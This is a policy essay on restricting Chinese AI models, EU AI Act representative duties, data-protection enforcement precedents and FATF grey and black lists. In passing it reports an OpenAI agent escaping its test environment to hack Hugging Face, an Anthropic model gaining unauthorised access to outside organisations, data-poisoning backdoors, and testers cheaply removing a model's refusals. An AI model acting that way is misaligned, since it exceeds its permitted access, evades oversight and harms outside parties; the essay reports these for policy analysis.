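Governments have the most control over their own computers. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on theirs in February 2025, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports. Several American states acted at about the same time. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes one state order that covered government devices, contractors using state equipment, and state wireless networks. That December, the annual US defence bill required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days, according to the national security website Lawfare.

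The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) extended this to federal civilian agencies in an order dated 24 July 2026 and made public on 19 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and must remove the companies' products or seek an exception. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. Agencies have 60 days to apply for an exception and need a compelling reason, such as a mission they could not otherwise carry out.

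It is too early to know how fully agencies have complied. Removing the DeepSeek app should be easy, because an agency can search its devices for it. Finding every product in which a supplier has used DeepSeek's weights is harder, particularly if the supplier hasn't said so.

The order also names only one developer, though Alibaba, Moonshot and others publish models that could replace DeepSeek's. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that even Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, has begun releasing weights. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, promotes a broader ban in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). His No Adversarial AI Act would bar all models from "foreign adversary" countries from federal systems.

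### Products built on the model

A government could instead regulate the finished product, whoever made the model inside it. The EU's AI Act gives regulators some powers to do this. But regulators and customers first have to know which model a product uses.

Cursor, a popular American tool for writing software, shows how easily a foreign model can go unnoticed inside a domestic product. Its maker, Anysphere, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and sold it under its own brand. The public learned of the Chinese base only when an independent developer identified it, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A company breaking a ban would presumably try harder to hide the model's origin than Anysphere, which was free to use the model and had no legal reason to hide it.

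The Trump administration has considered requiring US companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models, according to three people cited in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The aim is to discourage use of these models without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. Disclosure is less burdensome than a ban, but it depends just as much on companies knowing which models their suppliers have used.

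### How much Americans use Chinese models

No single figure measures the use of Chinese models, and the available ones count different things.

| Measure | Figure |
| --- | --- |
| Downloads from the leading open-model repository, year to November 2026 | 41% were of Chinese models |
| Use through OpenRouter, October 2026 | The top three models were all Chinese |
| DeepSeek's share of use through OpenRouter | About 9% in January 2026, 18% in June |
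| Downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, by April 2026 | More than 700 million |

The 41% comes from the House committees' joint report, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Download counts are a poor measure of use, because automated systems may download the same model thousands of times, while a company that downloads it once can serve millions of customers.

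OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers buy access to many models. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports its October ranking, which counts tokens. KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* puts DeepSeek's share at 27% and on that basis calls it the world's most used AI model. That claim goes too far, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and are probably more sensitive to price than most. Its figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, which overstates DeepSeek's share, and companies that run Chinese models on their own servers, which has the opposite effect.

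Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, writes that Chinese models went from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. These numbers closely resemble OpenRouter's own for that period, when Chinese models' share reached nearly 30% in the best weeks but averaged about 13% over the year. The growth is real, but it is doubtful that the numbers describe global workloads.

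Chinese models appeal mostly because of their price. In *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Li (2026) describes Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up that had been spending more on Anthropic's models than on the combined salaries of more than two dozen employees. The company switched to DeepSeek-V4 and cut the cost of running its AI to a tenth of what it had been. The magazine has an obvious interest in the story, but the company's founder gave the same account to the American broadcaster NPR.

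### The American debate in 2026

The US government considered broader measures for much of 2026 but held back from them. In 2025, an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. In June 2026 it emerged that the administration had not published the additions because it wanted to avoid tension with Beijing. Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) quotes a researcher as saying that the department had added nobody since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

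The Entity List probably would not have kept DeepSeek's models out anyway. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, describes it as a "soft blacklist", under which American suppliers need hard-to-get licences to sell to a listed company. It restricts what goes to the company, but people who download weights are receiving something from it. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already on the list, and anyone can still download its latest model. Listing DeepSeek might make American lawyers nervous about dealing with it and could limit its access to American technology, but it would not remove weights that people have already downloaded.

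The release of Kimi K3 in July revived talk of a US ban on Chinese AI models. Within a day, it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding ranking. Axios reported on 20 July that officials were considering ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The options included regulatory pressure, purchasing restrictions and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises the Axios report. Uko (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that an outright ban could be nearly impossible to enforce on downloadable weights.

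Start-ups also objected. In July, 179 technology founders and companies, represented by the Little Tech Association, asked the White House to preserve access to open-weight models, including foreign ones. They argued that broad restrictions would raise their costs and leave them dependent on a few large suppliers, and asked for safeguards against specific risks instead. The start-ups have a commercial interest in cheap models, but the large American developers have an equally strong interest in having them restricted.

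### The House committees' report

The Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November 2026. They had opened their investigation in April and used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as case studies.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 each on running 25 Chinese model families, its threshold for significant use. The committees learned of this use by asking the companies. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so the use would not have appeared in sales figures, customs records or contracts with Chinese companies.

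They reached five main findings:

- Chinese open-weight models are already common in the American economy, but much of their use is hard to trace.
- Companies choose them because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading models. The best American open-weight model ranked only tenth in an independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones.
- Part of China's progress comes from copying the capabilities of American models.
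- China promotes open release deliberately, to make other countries dependent on its technology.
- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

The finding on traceability has the strongest support because it rests on the companies' own accounts, while the claim about dependence is less secure. The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models seem harder to find than Huawei's equipment, but often quicker to replace. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months.

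The chairmen's 12 recommendations start with a national effort to compete by building American open-weight models and giving their developers access to federal computing resources. The chairmen also propose a standard for recording where a model comes from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They would keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban. They do not seek to stop Airbnb from using Qwen, a Chinese model, for customer service.

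Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, doubts that companies will act unless they are forced to. He says in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that they will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. If he is right, a bill of materials will change little unless buyers have a reason to act on it.

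### Chinese origin is not an oversight rating

None of these American measures is based on an assessment of how well China regulates AI. DHS justified its order by pointing out that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the intelligence services broad access to private companies' infrastructure, and that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". It did not examine whether Chinese regulators test models before release or investigate accidents. Most of its reasons would still apply if they did both thoroughly.

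The order also gives DeepSeek no obvious way to regain access. Exceptions depend on an agency's needs, not on whether the company or the Chinese government has fixed anything. The "foreign adversary" category in Moolenaar's bill works the same way. A model from a friendly country with no AI regulator would face neither restriction.

Distrust can still be a sensible reason to exclude a product, and it is sometimes a safety concern. Lohn cites research in which as few as 250 documents in the training data could plant a hidden trigger in a model. A government might reasonably worry that a rival had done this on purpose, since tests could miss it. But some fears justify broader measures than others. The House committees accept that running a Chinese model on American computers greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China. Concern about data is therefore a stronger reason to remove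 DeepSeek's app than to remove an American product that uses DeepSeek's weights. To justify removing the American product, DHS has to rely mainly on the possibility of hidden faults.

### Harm without entry

An unsafe aircraft has to enter a country's airspace to endanger people on the ground there, so when the EU keeps a dangerous airline out, it removes nearly all of the risk to people who stay in Europe. But an AI model can harm people in a country without anyone there using it.

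Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, they used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The South Korean ministries' block on DeepSeek did not affect the attack, and even a complete national ban would not have bound an attacker working from abroad.

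The value of a ban therefore depends on who causes the harm. Suppose a foreign model is involved in 100 harmful incidents a year in some country, and a ban persuades 90% of businesses but no criminals to stop using it. If businesses caused 80 of the incidents and criminals caused 20, the ban would leave 28, of which 8 would come from businesses. If the shares were reversed, it would leave 82. Bans work best against the harms of careless use, such as leaked data, insecure code or unfair loan decisions, and least well against cyberattacks and other deliberate misuse, which are among the main reasons governments worry about powerful models.

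Safety measures in the developer's home country also offer limited protection once a model's weights are public. Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools by itself, according to an assessment that the House committees cite. It initially refused about 95% of harmful requests, but testers reduced that to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. A regulator that checked only whether the released model refused such requests would have approved safeguards that a modestly funded criminal could remove. It would also have needed to assess whether the weights were safe to publish at all.

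### What a ban can still do

A ban would still reduce ordinary commercial use. Large companies have reputations to protect, as well as lawyers and auditors, and few would risk a fine to save money on customer service. Airbnb and DoorDash answered the committees' questions in detail, so a regulator with legal powers could probably get similar answers. The ban would be harder to enforce against small companies and individuals. It would also raise costs for some companies. Lindy.ai's AI bill would rise tenfold if it had to return to its old models at their old prices.

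A ban could deny the foreign developer some revenue, though less than one might expect from the number of users. DoorDash's 25 model families cost a total of at least $125,000 to run, but none of that went to the companies that trained them. A ban costs developers more when customers pay them directly for hosted models, as some American companies do. Ramp, which manages spending for more than 50,000 American businesses, listed DeepSeek among its fastest-growing software vendors in June. The potential loss may grow because some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

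The case for a ban is strongest in government systems. A government knows which computers it owns, can inspect them, and can make disclosure a condition of its contracts. The harms it fears, such as leaked files or hidden faults, come from its own use of the model, so ending that use removes them. The main obstacle is that Chinese models can be hidden inside other companies' products, so a reliable bill of materials, which lists a product's components, is more useful to an agency than a longer list of banned developers.

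## Can a country bind foreign AI providers through a local representative?

Blocking a foreign model is difficult once people can copy it. A government can instead try to control the company behind the model through an extraterritorial duty, a legal duty on people or companies outside its territory. The EU's AI Act imposes such duties and also requires many foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative, a person or company inside the EU with a written mandate to answer to the regulator. This gives the EU leverage over providers that want European business, but very little over those that don't.

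Unlike an aviation blacklist, a local-representative requirement does not involve judging the provider's home country. A provider in London has the same duties as one in San Francisco or Hangzhou, regardless of how well its government regulates AI or gets along with the EU.

### Which foreign providers the AI Act covers

The act, whose text appears in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), separates models from AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. Under Article 2, it covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. For systems, it also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use the system's output. A recruiter in Toronto who uses AI to rank applicants for a client in Munich could come under the act without selling any software in Europe.

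Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include downloads from a public repository, access through a programming interface and chatbots on a website. A start-up that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid service is probably covered, but a student who posts a model as a hobby probably isn't.

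The European Commission's guidelines also offer a rough test, which treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. This compute threshold is a tenth of the example threshold in the IAIO proposal, so it covers many modest models. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

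### What the representative does

Article 54 has applied since August 2025. A foreign provider must appoint a representative before it places a general-purpose model on the EU market, and the mandate must empower the representative to:

- check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties under the rules on models;
- keep a copy of that documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, along with the provider's contact details;
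- give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, the information it needs to judge compliance;
- cooperate with the authorities in any action over the model, including when another company has built it into a product.

The AI Office can deal with the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why.

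In theory, the duty to resign makes a paid agent report the provider that hired it, but it is doubtful how often that will happen. Stephenson Harwood's *The Role of the Authorised Representative under the EU AI Act* (2024) expects providers to appoint either a European subsidiary or a professional firm. A subsidiary would have to report its own parent company. A professional firm would lose a client, though one with many clients might value its reputation with the AI Office more than a single fee. A resignation warns the AI Office and leaves the provider in need of a new representative, but it does not take the model off the market.

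The act has a parallel scheme for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, under Article 22.

| | General-purpose models (Article 54) | High-risk systems (Article 22) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main supervisor | AI Office | Mostly national authorities |
| What the representative checks | Technical documentation and the provider's other duties | Technical documentation, the declaration of conformity, and whether the provider assessed conformity properly |
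| Additional work | Cooperation over products built on the model | Supplying the system's logs; registering it or checking the registration |
| Is the representative's name on public documents? | Not required | Yes, including the instructions for use |
| Fine on the representative itself | None specified | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Applies from | August 2025 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

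Lawyers disagree about whether authorities can fine a model provider's representative. Friedl, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, suggests that they can fine both kinds of representative, but the provision he cites lists only the duties in Article 22. A model provider's representative seems to risk little beyond its reputation and any payments its contract with the provider requires.

As another safeguard, the act requires a company that imports a high-risk system into the EU to check that the foreign provider has appointed a representative. The act defines no importer role for models, so a European company that downloads a foreign model does not have to make this check.

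### When open-source providers need a representative

Article 54 exempts many open-weight models. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. Such a provider is also exempt from most documentation duties, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training content.

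The Commission reads the licence condition strictly, so a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires large users to get separate permission. Some of the newer Chinese licences contain such terms, and providers that use them would need a representative regardless of the model's size.

The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which in the act mainly means that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

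A standard approximation for the operations used in training is

operations ≈ 6 × weights active for each token × tokens of training text

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, although the model was competitive with leading American models of the time. Efficient training can therefore keep a strong open-weight model exempt unless the Commission designates it. To justify designating it, the Commission would want details from the developer, and developers with no representative in Europe are the least likely to volunteer them.

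Providers also have extra time, until August 2027, to bring models they placed on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### Fines and withdrawal

Three articles set out what the authorities can do, and they apply to different people.

| Provision | Who acts | Against whom | What they can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 93 | Commission | Model providers | Request compliance or risk reduction; request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
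| Article 101 | Commission | Model providers | Fine up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Article 99 | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | Mainly those who provide, import, distribute or use AI systems, and their representatives | Fine up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |

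A model provider with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. A small provider with a turnover of €20 million could still face €15 million, because Article 101 uses the higher of the two limits. Article 99 uses the lower limit for small companies, so the same provider would risk at most €600,000 for most breaches involving a system.

The Commission has limited power to get a model withdrawn. Under Article 93 it can request that the provider withdraw the model, and if the provider ignores the request, the act provides for a fine under Article 101. Article 93 does not let the Commission order a repository to delete the weights or an internet company to block them. A provider with no presence in the EU that expects never to pay a fine has little reason to comply.

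The authorities have more direct tools for AI systems. In serious cases, the EU's general law on product safety enforcement lets them require internet companies to restrict access to a website that offers a dangerous product. So the EU is better equipped to stop a foreign chatbot than the model weights behind it.

### The changes of July 2026

The European Parliament and the Council amended the act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 22, to the dates in the table above. It did not change Articles 93 or 101, and its recitals mention no change to Article 54.

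The amendment increased the AI Office's power mainly over companies that make both a model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. For most such products, the AI Office now has the powers of a national product regulator. It can order access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. For a company that turns over €3.65 billion a year, that would be €500,000 a day. It can also inspect premises and seal records, but only premises inside the EU, so it has none to inspect if a provider has no European office.

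The amendment also requires member states to set penalties for "any infringement" by an operator, a term that includes authorised representatives. It is unclear whether this exposes the representatives of model providers to national fines, because the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on models.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the AI Office's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm Prighter represents model providers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He infers that the office expects providers to have already appointed a representative, drafted their documentation, and either signed the EU's code of practice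 or complied in another way. Mätzler has a commercial interest in companies taking representation seriously, but he saw the office's approach first-hand.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office asked the companies about two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent the requests after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

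Legal experts dispute whether the act applies to these incidents. The answer probably depends on Article 2, which excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the act may cover models that companies never release publicly. Both companies have offices and customers in Europe, so the case can show how much of their conduct the law covers, but it won't show whether the EU can bind a provider that has neither.

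A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far the AI Office does not seem to have fined a model provider or requested a withdrawal.

Staffing limits the office's oversight even of companies that cooperate. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. Yicai also reports that only eight of the 27 member states had named their national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. This delay matters most for high-risk systems, which national authorities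 will mostly supervise.

### Which providers have appointed one?

Outsiders mostly can't tell whether a foreign AI model provider has appointed a representative in the EU, because the EU's AI Act doesn't require a public register of them. The AI Office can ask for a copy of any representative's mandate, but it doesn't have to publish the names.

The large American providers could comply easily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have subsidiaries in Ireland that could serve as their representatives, though that does not prove that each has signed a mandate. Among Chinese providers, Alibaba has subsidiaries in Europe because it sells cloud services there. DeepSeek has no known office in the EU, and in the Italian case it denied that European law applied to it.

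Voluntary codes are a poor substitute for this information, because a company can refuse to sign one and still appoint a representative, or sign one without appointing a representative. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reported in August 2026 that about 190 organisations had signed an EU code on labelling AI-generated content and that the Chinese model developers were not among them, but this doesn't show whether those developers have representatives. A public register would cost little and would let European customers check a supplier before building a product on its model.

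### LocateFamily.com: a fine for having no representative

The EU has longer experience with representatives in data protection. Since 2018, the GDPR has required many foreign companies that handle Europeans' personal data to appoint one.

LocateFamily.com publishes people's names, addresses and telephone numbers, often without their knowledge. Europeans complained that they could not easily get their details removed. The Dutch data protection authority worked with nine other European authorities and Canada's privacy commissioner, and found that the website had no office or representative in the EU. In May 2021, the Dutch authority announced a €525,000 fine solely for failing to appoint a representative. It also ordered the website to appoint one or pay another €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000.

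The further penalty therefore stopped growing after twelve weeks. The website stayed online, and there is no public sign that its operator paid or appointed a representative. The authority could easily establish the breach, since a company either has a representative or doesn't. But the breach also meant that the authority had nobody in Europe to collect the money from.

### Clearview AI: large fines and no payment

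Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search tool based on them, mainly to police forces. A user uploads a picture of a stranger, and the tool finds other pictures of that person. European regulators found that Clearview had processed Europeans' biometric data illegally.

| Regulator | Announced | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
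| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring the earlier order | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The penalties within the EU total €95.7 million. The Italian and Greek regulators also faulted Clearview for having no EU representative. Clearview says that it has no office or customers in the EU and that these laws don't apply to it. It has apparently paid none of the fines.

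Britain is the only one of these countries where Clearview fought the fine in court. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were by then foreign law enforcement and security agencies, and the tribunal considered these outside the reach of British data law. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that decision, holding that the law does cover Clearview's monitoring of people in Britain. It sent the case back for a decision on the rest of the appeal. The ruling confirms that regulators can bind a company with no local presence, but it does not help them collect the fine.

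To collect the fines, the regulators would normally need an American court to enforce them. American courts often enforce foreign judgments over unpaid bills, but they generally refuse to enforce foreign fines, which they treat as penalties under another government's law. The regulators have nothing to seize in Europe unless Clearview moves money or property there.

European regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using Clearview without proper authorisation. The authority could enforce the fine because the police are based in Sweden, have a budget and must obey Swedish law. Fining customers can keep Clearview out of the European market, but the company can still keep Europeans' faces in its database for customers elsewhere.

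The most effective order against Clearview came from its home country. In 2022 the company settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law and agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private companies across the United States. In Europe, regulators and campaigners have looked for ways to hold individuals at the company liable. The Dutch authority said it was examining whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable, and the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025. A criminal case could make it risky for the company's managers to travel to Europe, but it would have little effect on managers who don't go there.

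### Representatives who can be liable

A data-protection representative is mainly a point of contact. European regulators' guidance does not make it liable for the foreign company's breaches, and in 2021 the High Court in London rejected an attempt to hold one liable for them. A representative for medical devices has much more responsibility.

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a foreign manufacturer must appoint an authorised representative before it sells in the EU. If the manufacturer has breached its duties under the regulation, both it and the representative are liable for defective devices. A patient in Lyon with a faulty implant could then claim full compensation from a representative in Dublin, without suing a manufacturer on another continent. The representative must also have permanent access to a qualified expert in device regulation.

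This liability gives the representative a financial reason to check its client. Suppose a firm charges €20,000 a year to represent a manufacturer, and estimates a 1% chance each year of paying a €10 million claim that it cannot recover. Its expected loss is €100,000 a year, five times its fee. It would have to charge more, insist on insurance and better evidence of safety, or refuse the client. A careless manufacturer would then find it expensive or impossible to hire a representative.

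The same rule would be harder to apply to general-purpose models. An implant has one purpose and a known number of patients, so an insurer can estimate the likely claims. Nobody can do that with much confidence for a model that millions of people may modify and use for anything, including crime. If the representative had to pay for all harm from the model, probably no firm would represent an open-weight provider. These providers would then be unable to comply, but they could still publish their models by ignoring the law. It would be more workable to make representatives liable only for their own failures, such as not checking the safety documents.

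The EU is moving partway towards the medical-device approach. Its new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let injured people claim from a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative. Courts have yet to decide whether a representative under Article 54 counts as one. The rules also exclude free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

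### A provider with no one in Europe

Suppose a start-up in country X uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and publishes the weights on an American repository under a fully open licence. Europeans can download the model, but the start-up has no office, revenue or representative in the EU. It sells a hosted version at home, so the free release is probably part of a commercial activity.

The law is fairly clear. The model is above the threshold for systemic risk, so the open-source exemption doesn't apply. The start-up should have notified the Commission, appointed a representative, tested the model for serious risks and secured it against theft, but it has done none of these things.

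The AI Office writes to the start-up and gets no answer. It can still download and test the model, but the tests won't show what else the start-up is training.

The Commission can then fine the start-up up to €15 million. Courts in the member states would enforce the decision against any property there, but the start-up has none, and a court in X has no obligation to help. The unpaid fine may become a problem later if the start-up wants to open a Paris office or sell itself to a company with European business. A start-up that expects to grow might therefore settle, while a state-backed laboratory or a group of volunteers could ignore the fine indefinitely.

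The Commission can also request that the start-up withdraw the model. If the start-up refuses, the repository might agree to remove it, but copies would remain.

On the Commission's reading, a European company that merely builds the model into a product does not take over the start-up's duties. It becomes the provider of a modified model only if it changes the original substantially, which the guidelines roughly define as using more than a third of the original training compute to modify it. For this model, that would be over 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than an ordinary business would use to adapt a model.

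The result would be different if the start-up's licence had clearly excluded the EU. Tencent, for example, has published models under a licence that excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. The guidelines then treat a European company that puts such a model into a product for the EU market as the model's provider. That company would have to document how someone else trained the model and assess its systemic risks, which few could do. The Commission's reading moves the duties from a company it can't reach to one it can. Oddly, this makes it legally dangerous for European businesses to use a model whose provider excludes Europe, but they face little legal risk if the provider simply ignores European law.

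The EU could fix much of this by extending the importer's duty to models. Before building a commercial product on a foreign model with systemic risk, a company would have to confirm that the model's provider had a representative. The start-up in X would then lose European users until it appointed one, much as an airline loses its routes. But as with the import ban in the IAIO proposal, the burden would fall mainly on the companies that used the model.

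## What do the money-laundering grey and black lists show?

A regulator that cannot collect a fine from a foreign company can still put pressure on the government that supervises it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) applies this kind of pressure over money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as honest income. It publishes a grey list of countries that are correcting weak controls under its monitoring, and a blacklist of countries it considers high-risk. FATF cannot fine or exclude anyone, so most of the penalty comes from banks and investors.

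Money laundering is in one way a closer precedent for AI than aviation is. A bank transfer, like a query to a hosted model, crosses borders electronically, without the official permission a plane needs to land. If FATF's lists work, a rating can be effective even when officials have no physical point of entry to close.

### From evaluation to the grey list

FATF has 40 members, two of which are regional organisations, and nine regional bodies extend its work to more than 200 jurisdictions. Its standards are 40 recommendations. *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, from U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, outlines what they require of governments. Banks must check their customers, investigators need adequate powers, and the authorities must be able to find out who really owns a company.

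Experts from other countries study each country's laws, visit it, and give it two sets of grades. The grades for technical compliance show whether the country has the laws and institutions that each recommendation requires. The grades for effectiveness measure results against 11 outcomes, such as whether the country investigates and prosecutes launderers. ICAO's audits similarly distinguish between having an aviation law and carrying it out.

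The Basel Institute on Governance's *FATF grey list* (2025) gives four criteria, any one of which can lead to listing:

- poor technical grades on 15 or more of the 40 recommendations;
- poor technical grades on at least three of six core recommendations, which include customer checks, record keeping and reports of suspicious transactions;
- low or moderate effectiveness on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low;
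- low effectiveness on six or more of the outcomes.

A country can therefore have every law FATF requires and still qualify for listing because it doesn't apply them. FATF gives priority to rich countries and to those with financial sectors above $10 billion. It now lists the poorest countries only in rare cases of high risk, and gives them longer to improve before listing them.

*How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025), from Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority, describes the later steps. A country that has done badly gets a year to improve without appearing on a public list. If it makes too little progress, a regional group drafts an action plan with it, the government commits to the plan at a high political level, and FATF adds the country to the grey list. The government then reports regularly on its progress. When it has completed the plan, experts visit to check that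 the reforms are working and will last. FATF's members then decide by consensus whether to remove the country from the list.

The whole process takes years. Four countries joined the grey list in 2026, 17 to 20 months after their evaluations were adopted, according to the dates in FATF's *grey list* (2026). U4 puts the usual stay on the list at two to five years. Monaco joined in June 2024. Its plan required it to ask other countries more often to seize criminals' assets, and to give more resources to investigating judges and the unit that receives banks' reports. FATF decided in June 2026 that Monaco had substantially completed the plan, sent a team to check, and removed it from the list on 30 October. Iceland and Malta needed only about a year. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021, and all the deadlines in its plan have expired.

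### The blacklist and the current lists

FATF may move a country to the blacklist if its government won't commit to a plan or makes too little effort to carry it out. It then urges every country to apply enhanced due diligence, meaning extra checks on customers and on where their money comes from. In the worst cases it calls for countermeasures, which can include refusing to let the listed country's banks open branches or limiting financial dealings with it.

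| Status on 30 October 2026 | Countries and territories | What FATF asks of others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blacklist, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Extra checks and restrictions |
| Blacklist, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Extra checks in proportion to the risk |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | Take the listing into account |

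The names come from *What are FATF Blacklist and Grey List Countries?* (2026), by the compliance consultancy AML UAE. FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its grey list. It also warned Vietnam about slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

By October 2024, FATF had reviewed 137 countries and jurisdictions, publicly listed 112 of them and removed 85, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. That left 24 on the grey list and three on the blacklist. AML UAE's history of changes shows eight additions to the grey list and 14 removals since then, leaving 18.

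Of the 112 countries listed, 85 have been removed, which looks impressive next to the EU Air Safety List, which kept Kyrgyzstan's airlines out for twenty years. Some of the removed countries were later listed again. Uganda left the grey list in November 2017 and was back on it by February 2020. Cambodia, Nicaragua, Panama and Pakistan have also been on it more than once.

### Russia, suspended but not listed

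FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, and FATF (2026) confirmed in June that the suspension stands. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, but Russia is on neither list. The suspension was a response to Russia's conduct towards another country, whereas the lists are supposed to rate a country's oversight of money laundering.

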